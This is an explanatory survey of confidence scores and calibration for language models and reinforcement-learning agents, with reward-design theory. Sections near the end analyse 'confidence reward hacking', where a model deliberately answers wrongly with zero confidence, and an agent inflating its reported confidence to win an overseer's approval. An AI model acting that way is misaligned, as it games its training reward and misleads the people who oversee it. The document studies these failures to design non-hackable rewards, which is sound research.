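# How reliable are learned confidence scores for language models and reinforcement-learning agents, compared with other uncertainty estimates?

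## Confidence scores and how their reliability is measured

A confidence score is a number that estimates how likely a machine-learning model's output is to be correct or safe, whether that output is a language model's answer to a question, an image classifier's diagnosis or a robot's next move. Some scores are by-products of generating the output. For example, a language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and those probabilities can serve as a rough confidence score. Developers can also train a model to produce scores, usually using outputs already marked right or wrong. These are called learned confidence scores.

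Neither kind of confidence score should be taken at face value. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study of commercially available models, found that the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. This overconfidence was greater on hard tasks, and the models were underconfident on the easiest ones.

### What a confidence score is for

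The simplest use of a confidence score is abstention, where a system declines to answer if its confidence p is below some threshold t. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set the threshold, since it depends on the stakes. Suppose a right answer earns one point, declining to answer earns nothing and a wrong answer loses three. Answering then has an expected value of p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 0.75. The rule works if p is the real chance of being right. A model whose "80%" answers are right 60% of the time will still give them and lose an average of 0.6 points on each.

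A system can also use low confidence to decide when to rely on a person, another sensor or another model. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the examples of a diagnostic network that passes doubtful cases to a doctor and a self-driving car that relies on its other sensors when its obstacle detector has low confidence. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, routed a question from a small language model to a larger one whenever the small model's answers to it varied too much.

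When a model has produced several answers to the same question, one can be chosen by its confidence score, and Wu and colleagues found that choosing by their trained scores worked better than a majority vote. Picking the top-scoring answer requires less of the scores than abstention does, because the right answer only has to score above the wrong ones and the exact values hardly matter.

An agent, meaning a system that works through a task in many steps, must repeatedly decide whether to continue, stop, or hand the task to a person. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) defines the relevant confidence at step t as the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. Hathidara argues that the correctness of the current step is a poor target because a long task allows many valid routes.

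### Some vocabulary from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state and takes an action according to its policy, the rule (nowadays usually a neural network) that maps states to actions. The environment responds with a reward r, a number for how good the step was. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight:

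$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

Research on safe reinforcement learning often adds a second signal, the cost, which counts damage or broken rules separately from the reward, so that a robot cannot make up for a collision by arriving early. A value function estimates the expected return from a given state under the current policy. An action-value function, written Q(s, a), estimates the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. A separate network that learns the value function alongside the policy is called a critic.

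Language models fit the same scheme. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward often comes only at the end, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### Learned scores

Verbalized confidence is a score that the model writes out as text. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), a model answers arithmetic questions and adds a line such as "Confidence: 59%". In one variant, the model used labels instead of percentages, and arbitrary first names ("john", "sam", "matt") worked very slightly better than an ordered scale from "lowest" to "highest". The labels therefore seem to get their meaning more from training than from ordinary usage. Later methods use reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model reasons, answers and then states its confidence as a number, and its reward depends on both the answer and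 how well the number fits the outcome. Hathidara's agent writes an integer from 0 to 100 beside every action.

A confidence score can also come from a classifier instead of the model's text. The classifier reads the question, with or without a proposed answer, and estimates the probability of a correct answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) built one that reads only the question, and they named its output P(IK), for "I know". They drew 30 answers to each question from the model. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they put 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" into the training set. They then trained an extra output layer together with the rest of the model. A high P(IK) doesn't always indicate knowledge. If a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 picks an integer at random, it will be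 right about three times in four, which would give it a P(IK) near 0.75. Kadavath and colleagues also raise the possibility that such a classifier learns how hard a question is for anyone rather than what this particular model knows.

A probe is a cheaper relative. It is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. The model itself stays as it was. For an activation vector h the probe computes

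$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training fits the weights w and the offset b to answers already marked right or wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used a probe of this kind on the model's final hidden state as a simpler stand-in for P(IK).

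The value function of a reinforcement-learning agent can also serve as a confidence score. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting, the expected return is the probability of success. Wu and colleagues use the critic's output at the last token of an answer directly as the confidence score. Because the critic is trained to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and the actual return, its output should approach that probability. Discounting makes the value lower than the probability of success. With γ = 0.9, a certain success ten steps away has a value of about 0.35. When rewards are points in a game, the value measures how good a situation is, not how reliable the estimate is.

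### Estimates that need no such training

Token probability is the most direct alternative. The probability of a whole answer s to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

The product of an answer's token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60, and fifty give 0.08, even though every token has the same probability. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the log-probabilities, which they say has "little theoretical justification" but some empirical success. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averages the token probabilities themselves, which gives 0.95 in both cases. Both averages measure how expected the wording was, and they tend to be overconfident once developers have turned a raw text predictor into an assistant.

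P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, measures a model's confidence in its own answer. The prompt shows the question and the proposed answer, followed by the options (A) true and (B) false, and the score is the probability that the model assigns to (A). Another version of the prompt first lists several other answers that the model gave to the same question. This helped significantly on short-answer tasks, but less on tasks with long answers, such as writing code.

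The estimates so far attach to one answer. Entropy attaches to the question, because it measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible answers. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reserves "confidence" for the former and "uncertainty" for the latter. Predictive entropy is

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\log_2 P(y \mid x)$$

in bits. Take a model that gives its best answer a probability of 0.5. If one rival holds the other half, the entropy is 1 bit; if fifty rivals hold 0.01 each, it is 3.8 bits. The confidence in the best answer is the same in both cases. Nobody can list every possible answer of a language model, so in practice researchers estimate the entropy from a handful of samples, or settle for the average entropy of the next-token distribution at each position.

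Plain entropy has a defect in free text, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different answers. Semantic entropy repairs this in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues take ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers share a group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model makes that judgment.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over the groups. A discrete version, for models that do not expose probabilities, uses each group's share of the samples.

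Mudgal gives an example in which a model with half a billion parameters answered "D" to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B. Its token entropy was 0.000 bits, which suggests complete certainty. However, five fresh samples came out as D, A, B, D and C. Grouped by answer, D has a share of 0.4 and the other three have 0.2 each, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.922 bits out of a possible 2.32.

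The method depends on how answers are grouped. For a question in Farquhar and colleagues' data about when a television service was launched, "1998" and "1 October 1998" were treated as different meanings, which made the model look uncertain. More fundamentally, the method cannot detect errors that the model repeats every time. If the model has learned a common misconception, all ten samples agree and the entropy is zero.

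Answer consistency is a simpler measure that uses the same samples. It is the share of samples that agree with a given answer, so "D" in Mudgal's example scores 0.4. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) shows that consistency can underrate a correct answer when a question has several. When asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model gives the right answer in 18 of 20 samples, so the consistency is 0.9. When asked to name an over-the-counter drug for a headache, it is again right in 18 samples, but 6 name acetaminophen and 12 name ibuprofen, so acetaminophen scores only 0.3.

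Two further methods look for disagreement between networks instead of between samples of text. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of a network's units at each pass. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave a theoretical reading of it as approximate Bayesian inference, which opened the way to Monte Carlo dropout: leave the random switching on at prediction time, run the same input T times, and take the variance of the outputs ŷ as the uncertainty,

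$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t^{\,2} - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t\Big)^2$$

*Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) lists several problems with interpreting Monte Carlo dropout as Bayesian: researchers dispute whether the method is Bayesian, it is highly sensitive to the dropout setting, and its results agree poorly with true Bayesian posteriors.

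An ensemble estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several separately trained networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed this as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods. Training many full networks takes a lot of computation, so *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) used a less demanding version for an agent's action values. Ten output layers, or "heads", share the same lower layers, and in one setting each training example has a 0.7 probability of being used to train any given head. The variance of the ten outputs is the uncertainty estimate.

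Some scores are hard to classify as learned or not learned. Verbalized confidence from a model that was never trained to give it looks the same as the trained kind, but it depends on habits the model picked up from text and general fine-tuning, so here it counts as an untrained baseline. P(True) requires no training, but its prompt often includes worked examples, so Farquhar and colleagues call it supervised "in-context". An ensemble consists entirely of trained networks, but they are trained on the task, and their disagreement is a by-product. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) deliberately combines sampling with a learned score. It computes an entropy from many samples, converts it into a probability, and trains the model to state that probability directly. The resulting score counts as learned, although its training targets come from sampling.

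The estimates also differ in price, and in whether their raw output is a probability at all.

| Estimate | Trained to predict success? | Work beyond producing the answer | Raw output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence after training | Yes | A few more tokens, sometimes extra reasoning | 0 to 100% |
| Classifier | Yes | One pass of the classifier | 0 to 1 |
| Probe | Yes | Almost none, but needs access to activations | 0 to 1 |
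| Value function | Yes, through the reward | One pass of the critic | Expected return |
| Token probability | No | None, but needs access to probabilities | 0 to 1 |
| P(True) | No | One more prompt, plus samples in the stronger version | 0 to 1 |
| Predictive entropy | No | Several sampled answers | 0 upward; high means uncertain |
| Semantic entropy | No | Several sampled answers and comparisons of meaning | 0 upward; high means uncertain |
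| Answer consistency | No | Several sampled answers | 0 to 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | No | Repeated passes of one network | Variance |
| Ensemble | No | Training and running every member | Variance |

### Ignorance and chance

A model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in what is being predicted, or from information the data never include, so more of the same data would not help. Sedlmeier and colleagues illustrate both with the distances cars travel on a highway. If the records give each car's travel time but not its speed, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because the distances will look random however many cars are recorded. If the records include speed but every car so far has driven at the same speed, the uncertainty is epistemic, because the effect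 of speed is unknown but learnable.

The choice of estimate for a given purpose depends on this distinction. Networks in an ensemble give similar predictions where training data were plentiful and different ones where data were sparse, so their disagreement reflects gaps in what they have learned and may expose inputs that are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. A probability of success mixes the two sources of uncertainty. A score of 0.5 may describe a fair coin whose odds the model has learned exactly, or a question about which it has learned nothing. The difference need not matter to someone deciding whether to bet, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to collect more data or trust the agent in a new building. Entropy over sampled answers also mixes the two sources, and Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate them. As the headache example shows,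 this entropy can also include variation among answers that does not reflect doubt about whether any of them is true.

### Calibration, the Brier score and ranking

A score is calibrated if its values match frequencies. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Formally, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p. No finite data set can test this for every value, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

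$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Here n is the number of answers, B_m is the set of answers in bin m, and a perfect ECE is zero. Binning conventions vary. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used 10 bins with equal numbers of answers, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

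The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25 on any data. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating one's true probability gives the best expected result. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) splits the score into the squared error of the estimated probability and the term p*(1 − p*), where p* is the true probability of success. No estimator can remove the second part. Even a perfect forecaster of fair coin flips scores 0.25, so a Brier score is meaningful only when compared with other scores on the same questions.

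AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and scores that perfectly separate correct from incorrect outputs give 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be used to evaluate an entropy or a variance, with its sign reversed, as easily as a probability.

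ECE can rank two estimators differently from the Brier score and AUROC. Suppose a model gives ten answers, six right and four wrong. The first estimator gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. All the answers fall in one bin with an accuracy of 0.6, so the ECE is 0. The Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. All 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. The second estimator gives 0.9 to every right answer and 0.7 to every wrong one. Every right answer now has a higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1.0. But confidence differs from accuracy by 0.1 in the bin of right answers and by 0.7 in the bin of wrong ones, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34. The Brier score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.7² = 0.202.

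The first estimator has a perfect ECE and the second has a poor one. Yet the first is useless for deciding which answers to withhold, while a threshold of 0.8 on the second would remove every error. The Brier score, which rewards both calibration and separating correct answers from incorrect ones, is slightly better for the second. ECE also depends on how the scores are binned. If a single wide bin held all ten of the second estimator's scores, the average confidence would be 0.82 against an accuracy of 0.6, and the ECE would drop to 0.22.

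*CALIBER* (2026) warns that a model that always predicts its average accuracy can appear well calibrated without indicating which answers are wrong. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reports an estimator that came close to this in a test of agents. Its predictions clustered around a mean of 0.69 while the agent succeeded 73% of the time, so its calibration error was low and its AUROC was poor. Two models can also rank answers equally well but differ greatly in calibration. Jenane and colleagues trained one model with a Brier-score reward and another on their entropy-based targets, then tested both on school mathematics problems unlike the training questions. Both had an AUROC of 0.67, but the ECE was 33% for the first and 3% for the second.

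Some researchers measure rejection accuracy, which is the accuracy on the answers that remain after the system declines the least confident ones. In the ten-answer example, keeping the top six answers gives an accuracy of 100% with the second estimator and 60% on average with the first. Farquhar and colleagues summarize rejection accuracy over all cut-offs as the area under the rejection accuracy curve. Unlike AUROC, this area rises when the model gets better at the task, even if its confidence scores don't improve.

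### Changing the scale of a score

Poor calibration is often easy to repair, provided that someone has a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to a raw score s,

$$q = \sigma(a s + b)$$

and chooses a and b to give the highest likelihood to the marked answers. As long as a is positive, a higher raw score always gives a higher probability, and AUROC does not change. *VLAConf* (2026), on confidence for robot policies, fixes the sign of the slope in advance for this reason. The method turns an entropy or a variance into a probability just as well, with a negative slope.

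Temperature scaling has a single parameter. A classifier computes a raw number, or logit, z for each possible class and converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Temperature scaling first divides them all by a constant T, which it fits on marked examples:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that with two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the shift b. Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of one 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% by fitting T alone.

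Rescaling can sometimes change how inputs rank by confidence. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes for a given input. With three or more classes, however, it can change the order of different inputs by their top probability. For example, if one image has class probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 and another has 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, the top probabilities at T = 0.5 become 0.51 and 0.63, and the second image overtakes the first. This reordering cannot happen when the score is a single number per answer.

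In the ten-answer example, Platt scaling could push the second estimator's 0.9 toward 1 and its 0.7 toward 0, and both its ECE and its Brier score would approach zero. Temperature scaling could not do this because it has no shift term, so a confidence of 0.7 stays above 0.5 at every temperature. Neither method can help the first estimator, which would still give every answer the same score. Discrimination is therefore harder to add than calibration, because a developer with labelled data can calibrate scores afterwards but cannot separate two answers with the same score by rescaling.

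Guo and colleagues assume that the marked examples and the later inputs come from the same distribution, so a correction fitted to trivia questions is not guaranteed to work on legal ones. If there are few marked examples, the classifier may also happen to make no mistakes on them. Mattei and Loureiro show that the best-fitting temperature is then zero, which makes the classifier completely certain of every prediction. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the correction can never make the model more confident.

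### Measuring an agent's confidence

The same metrics apply to agents, but a single figure can overstate how informative an agent's confidence scores are. Hathidara labels every step of an attempt with the attempt's final outcome and then computes AUROC over all steps together. A step's score may rank correctly because it reflects how well the attempt is going, which is what a supervisor wants to learn, but it may also rank correctly because the task is easy or because the step number alone predicts the outcome. In TextWorld, a text-based game environment, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached an AUROC of 0.855, while the agent's trained confidence reached 0.722.

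Hathidara therefore adds narrower comparisons. One compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes the effect of task difficulty. Another also matches the attempts by step number. A third uses only the first step, before the environment has given feedback on any action, where a good result can reflect little more than an estimate of task difficulty. A confidence score that does well on all steps together but fails within a task can still help decide which tasks to give the agent, but not when a supervisor should interrupt one.

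## Theory: which rewards make honest confidence the best strategy

Reinforcement learning pushes a model toward the behavior with the highest expected reward, so it can teach honest confidence only if honesty maximizes that reward. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right, c the confidence it states, and y the outcome, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A footnote in *Beyond Binary Rewards* explains that, because a finished answer is either right or wrong, p is the probability given what the model knows and can work out.

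### A reward for correctness alone

The usual reward in reasoning training is y itself, so its expected value is p whatever confidence the model states. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 on average whether it writes "30%" or "100%", so this reward does not favor the honest number.

The same reward discourages "I don't know". Graders usually mark that reply as wrong, which scores 0, while a blind guess among four options scores 0.25 on average. Taking away a point for each error doesn't help if abstaining loses the same point, because guessing is then still the better choice whenever p is above zero, as Wu and colleagues note. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters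 wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

### Subtracting the squared error

*Beyond Binary Rewards* keeps the point for correctness and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence:

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

A right answer now earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². Weighting the two by their chances gives the expected reward:

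$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,[1-(1-c)^2] - (1-p)\,c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

Both parts of the paper's theorem follow from the last expression. The term (c − p)² is zero only when c equals p, so honest confidence maximizes the expected reward for any given answer. That reward is then p², which grows with p, so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right. Suppose a model has two candidate answers, with chances of 0.6 and 0.3 of being right. With honest confidence, they earn 0.36 and 0.09 on average. Giving the weaker answer with a confidence of 0.9 would earn −0.27 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, which is worse than any honest attempt with some chance of success.

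However, the incentive to improve is weaker when success is unlikely. Raising the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 0.17 to the expected reward, but raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 adds only 0.02. A plain correctness reward would add 0.10 in both cases. On the hardest questions, an honest attempt therefore earns barely more reward than giving up. A proof about which behavior is best cannot guarantee that training will pick up such a small difference.

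### Penalties that reward failure

A developer who cares a lot about calibration might double the penalty, making the reward y − 2(c − y)². For any given answer the honest confidence is still the best. But the honest expected reward is now

$$p - 2p(1-p) = 2p^2 - p$$

which is −0.12 at p = 0.3. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 still earns 0. The model does better by making sure that it is wrong and saying so. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. With the doubled penalty it pays on every question where p is below one half. If k is the weight of the penalty, it pays whenever p is below 1 − 1/k, so a weight of 1 is the heaviest that never rewards failure.

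Log loss, the other common scoring rule, fails in the same way. It adds ln c to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − c) to the reward for a wrong one. With one point for correctness, the honest expected reward is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is negative for every p below about 0.648. A model that is 60% sure of its answer would earn more by writing nonsense. The table gives the honest expected reward under each scheme. In every column, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0.

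| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Minus squared error | Minus twice the squared error | With log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

A larger bonus for correctness reduces the problem with log loss but can't eliminate it. The penalty for being right grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero, so for any finite bonus, some questions are hard enough that a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward than a real attempt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* therefore extends its theorem only to scoring rules with bounded penalties. Another remedy keeps the confidence away from 0 and 1. Tan and colleagues convert a stated integer i from 0 to 100 into (i + 0.5)/101, which makes the lowest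 possible confidence 1/202. In one scheme they also divide the log terms by ln 202, or about 5.3, so that a right answer with the lowest confidence earns exactly 0 instead of a large negative number.

Some methods reward calibration but not correctness. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one based on log loss as a game in which the model bets on its own answer, and cites a proof that the optimal policy is perfectly calibrated. The proof does not guarantee accuracy, because a model that answers every question wrongly with a confidence of 0 is also perfectly calibrated. Such a model earns the highest possible reward, and answering wrongly on purpose is much easier than being right every time.

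### The conditions for a non-hackable reward

Tan and colleagues ask which rewards avoid the problem in general. They allow any pair of smooth functions, f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, and call the pair a non-hackable confidence reward if it meets three conditions:

1. Interpretability: f rises with c and g falls, so confidence helps a right answer and hurts a wrong one.
2. Proper scoring: for every p, the expected reward p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c) is highest at c = p and nowhere else.
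3. Best effort: the honest expected reward, p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), rises with p.

The doubled penalty and log loss meet the first two conditions but not the third. A weak version of the definition allows ties. The plain correctness reward meets it, because reporting honest confidence earns as much reward as reporting any other confidence.

The three conditions reduce to a short test. If the expected reward peaks at c = p, its slope there must be zero, which means p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0. Rearranging shows that two ratios must be equal at every confidence, and their common value defines a function h:

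$$h(c) = \frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c}$$

The slope of the expected reward is then (c − p) h(c). If h is negative everywhere, the expected reward rises until c reaches p and falls afterwards, which is proper scoring. Best effort depends on the slope of the honest expected reward, which is f(p) − g(p). A negative h also makes f rise and g fall, so this gap is smallest near p = 0 and only has to be checked there. A reward is therefore non-hackable if h exists and is negative everywhere, and if, at almost no confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

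For the squared-error reward with weight k, h is −2k, which is negative. At zero confidence, a right answer earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward passes exactly when k is at most 1. For log loss, h is −1/(c(1 − c)), which is also negative, but log loss fails because the reward for a right answer falls to minus infinity as confidence approaches zero.

In practice, models state confidence in whole percentages. Tan and colleagues prove that the best choice is then the whole percentage just above or just below p, so rounding does little harm.

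Two rewards can both make honest confidence the best strategy and still penalize errors differently. One of Tan and colleagues' schemes gives a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 0.5 lowers it by only 0.05. With the squared-error reward, either mistake lowers it by 0.04. A perfectly trained model would state 0.7 under both rewards. For a model that can only approximate its chance of being right, Tan and colleagues' reward creates an incentive to err low, while the squared-error reward favors neither direction. In training, Tan and colleagues mostly saw biases in the predicted order.

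### Confidence rewards as averages over thresholds

The decision whether to answer leads to the same family of rewards. In the earlier example, a penalty of 3 points per error made answering worthwhile only above a confidence of 0.75. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes t the break-even point. Kalai and colleagues prefer an equivalent version in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, because people find it easier to see that they should guess only when their chance of being right is above t. They also propose stating the rule in the question itself, since a model can't adapt to stakes it isn't given. They call this an open rubric, and with it GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

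Wu and colleagues first tried to train a model on randomly chosen thresholds stated in the prompt, but its behavior hardly depended on them. They then had the model state a confidence c and calculated what it would have earned at every threshold, counting it as answering where t is below c and as abstaining where t is above. With abstention credit and all thresholds equally likely, the average is

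$$\int_0^c y\,dt + \int_c^1 t\,dt = cy + \frac{1-c^2}{2}$$

Doubling this and subtracting 1, which doesn't change the incentives, gives 2cy − c². Since y is either 0 or 1, this equals y − (c − y)², the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The derivation also shows why honesty is the best strategy. A model that overstates its confidence answers at some thresholds where abstaining has a higher expected reward, and one that understates it abstains at some where answering does.

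Thresholds don't have to be equally likely. Let w(t) be a non-negative weight on each threshold. In the version with error penalties, the averaged reward is

$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

Tan and colleagues prove that every such reward is at least weakly non-hackable. They also prove the converse, that every weakly non-hackable reward has this form, up to adding a constant to f and an equal or smaller constant to g. The weight and the function h determine each other through w(t) = −(1 − t)h(t).

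Choosing a confidence reward thus means choosing which thresholds matter most. The squared-error reward corresponds to w(t) = 2(1 − t), which gives little weight to thresholds near 1. Errors there carry large penalties, with one wrong answer at t = 0.99 losing 99 points. The reward that gives c for a right answer weights all thresholds equally on this scale, so it penalizes overconfidence more.

### Value functions

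A value function trained with squared error estimates the probability of success for the same reason that the expected squared-error reward is highest for honest confidence. If the probability of success is p and the value function predicts v, its expected squared error is (v − p)² + p(1 − p), as with the Brier score, and is lowest when v equals p. For answers that are right 70% of the time, predicting 0.7 gives an average squared error of 0.21, and predicting 1 gives 0.30.

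Splitting the work between a policy and a critic also removes the incentive to fail on purpose. The policy writes the answers and is rewarded only for correctness. The critic cannot reduce its error by making answers wrong, because it doesn't write them. A developer can therefore weight the critic's error as heavily as they like without bringing back the incentive that doubling the penalty created.

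However, the critic's best prediction depends on which questions it can distinguish. Suppose half the questions have a success rate of 0.9 and the other half have a rate of 0.3. If the critic cannot distinguish the two groups, its best prediction is 0.6 for every question, which is calibrated but has no discrimination. The critic's target also moves during training, because p changes whenever the policy improves.

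### When stated confidence also wins approval

So far the stated confidence has affected only the accuracy score. In use, it may also decide what a system is allowed to do. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study an agent that proposes an action, reports its confidence and acts only if an overseer approves. If the overseer approves with probability q(c), and approval is worth R to the agent, the agent's payoff is, up to a constant,

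$$V(c) = -w_C\,(c-p)^2 + w_A\,q(c)\,R$$

where the weights w_C and w_A set how much calibration and autonomy matter.

Suppose the overseer approves everything at 0.8 or above, and the agent's best action has a 0.6 chance of success. Let w_C be 1. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.6 increases the expected calibration penalty by 0.2² = 0.04. If approval is worth 0.1, the gain is larger than the added penalty, so the agent will report exactly 0.8. It will do the same for any action with a chance of success between about 0.48 and 0.8. If approval is worth only 0.03, the agent will honestly report 0.6, because the added penalty is larger than the gain.

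A smooth approval rule shifts the best report by roughly w_A R q′(p)/(2w_C), so the best report overstates confidence wherever higher reported confidence makes approval more likely. This happens even with a linear rule. If the chance of approval equals the reported confidence and approval is worth 0.1, every report rises by 0.05, except those already close to 1. An overseer could subtract this constant shift, but a linear rule would still approve bad actions fairly often. Lovén and colleagues prove that as long as the stake is not too large, a sharp threshold is the overseer's best rule and no linear rule matches it.

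From this they argue for a trilemma. If some of the most useful actions fall below the approval threshold, an agent cannot always choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and also avoid being stopped. This is true almost by definition, because the overseer sets the threshold to stop actions that are likely to fail, and an honest agent will be stopped when its best action is one of them. The more substantial claim is that a reward for approval gives the agent a reason to exaggerate its confidence. That claim depends on several premises.

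The most important assumption is that the agent gets the same reward for approval whether or not the action succeeds. The result changes if a success adds 1 to the reward and a failed action subtracts t/(1 − t), as in Kalai and colleagues' framework, where t is the approval threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 and a 0.6 chance of success, the expected reward from approval would be 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1, so exaggerating confidence to win approval would hurt the agent. A developer who controls the whole reward can therefore remove the conflict. Lovén and colleagues assume that the benefit of approval is intrinsic to the agent and beyond the designer's control. Their assumption fits best when the pressure to exaggerate comes from a source such as a reward model trained on human preferences, which may score confident-sounding answers higher.

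The distortion is also limited, because an optimal report differs from the true chance of success by at most the square root of w_A R/w_C. This is 0.32 in the example and would be 0.1 if the stake were ten times smaller. An overseer who knows the stake can allow for the exaggeration. To admit only actions with at least a 0.6 chance of success, the overseer would set the threshold at 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92. Agents with a chance above 0.6 would then find it worthwhile to report at least 0.92, and agents below 0.6 would not. The decisions would be right, although many of the reported numbers would be false. But this works only if the stake is the same for all actions, because the right threshold depends on the stake.

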